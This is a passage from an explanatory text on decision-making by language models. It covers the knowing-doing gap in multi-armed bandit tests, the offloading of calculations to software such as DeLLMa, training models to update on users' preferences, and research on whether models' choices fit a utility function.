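The model calculated correctly about nine times out of ten (the paper's text gives 87%, but the top row adds up to 90%). After a correct calculation, it still took the greedy action 64% of the time and the best action only 24% of the time. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

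The models also explored too little when they chose their own strategy. Given ten buttons and 50 steps, the two larger models tried only 65% of the buttons on average, and the smallest tried 40%. The smallest also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its record, even if its reward was low.

In further experiments, Schmied and colleagues made the models try every button once at the start. The largest model then did almost as well as the upper-confidence-bound rule, so it could use the information it had gathered. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning also helped. The smallest model's average score at tic-tac-toe against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1.

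Gemma2 dates from 2024, so these percentages don't describe the agents of late 2026. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons on an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps, and chose the right button in 41.6% of those. Additional training raised the figures to 16.5% and 50.3%. A random guess would be right a third of the time, so this model's main problem was the calculation.

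On other tasks, stronger systems still show a gap between what they know and what they do. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) paired each decision with factual questions about the same situation. For every strong system tested, including a reasoning model, most errors came from decisions where the system knew the relevant facts. Some systems failed to combine the facts, some followed irrelevant cues, and some chose the wrong next sub-goal. In simulated household tasks, a model called JEV read the situation almost perfectly. Telling it the next sub-goal raised its score by 16 points, while giving it more facts could not produce the same gain.

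*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compared what models believed with what they did in small grid worlds described in text. A model's preference for one action sharpened around a particular point in its reasoning, but changes in its beliefs didn't consistently explain changes in that preference. When the researchers inserted the beginning of the reasoning from another decision, the model's action tended to follow the inserted text. So the written reasoning can affect the action even when the model's beliefs don't explain it. The experiments don't show what caused each failure.

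The gap also means that the converse of Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't hold, because a system may have an accurate model and still choose badly.

### Making a language model follow the steps

Software can perform the steps that a language model does unreliably. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends having the model write an algorithm and then running it on an external interpreter. In the button game, the model would write a program for the upper-confidence-bound rule, and the program would choose the button.

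*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) divides a decision in a similar way. The model lists the unknown factors that matter, estimates how likely each value is, and ranks combinations of actions and possible states. Ordinary software then turns the rankings into utilities and finds the action with the highest expected utility. In tests on choices such as which crop to plant or which stock to buy, the method was up to 40% more accurate than competing methods when used with leading models of the time.

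DeLLMa makes the reasoning easier to check, since a user can see which probability or utility led to the recommendation. But the probabilities and utilities still come from the model, so a careful calculation can start from poor guesses. Accuracy, the share of choices that turned out best, is also an imperfect measure here, because a rational choice often turns out worse than an alternative.

In 2025 Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried to improve the fifth step by training. They had language models recommend flights to simulated users over five rounds. After each round, the user revealed which of three flights she preferred, so the model could infer how much she cared about price, duration and so on. Without special training, most models improved little after the first round. The researchers then trained several small models to imitate a program that conditionalised on each choice. This worked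 better than training them on the correct answers, even though the program often guessed wrong in the early rounds, when it had little evidence. The skill also carried over from flights to hotels and online shopping. These tasks all involve learning one user's tastes from a few choices, so they don't show that the models would update correctly about other things.

### Whether language models have utility functions

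A language model has no utility function that its designers wrote down. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues examined whether its choices fit one anyway. They described many possible outcomes, asked models which of two they preferred, and repeated the questions in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ²:

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

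Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference in utility into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test gave answers that fitted this formula more closely and contained fewer circular preferences. Their preferences among lotteries also came closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. This trend agrees with Omohundro's prediction that more capable systems would be more coherent, although the models had not redesigned themselves. Their consistency may come from human writing or from the training companies use to shape their answers.

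Critics doubt that such answers reveal stable preferences. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences models expressed in surveys changed considerably with the format of the question.

Forced choices also hide gaps in a model's preferences. If a model always picks the outcome listed first, averaging over both orders gives 50%, which looks like indifference. To tell a gap from indifference, a researcher could improve one outcome slightly, like the soldier's raise, and see whether the model then chooses it reliably. Even consistent answers wouldn't show that a model acts on them, and the button game gives a reason to check.
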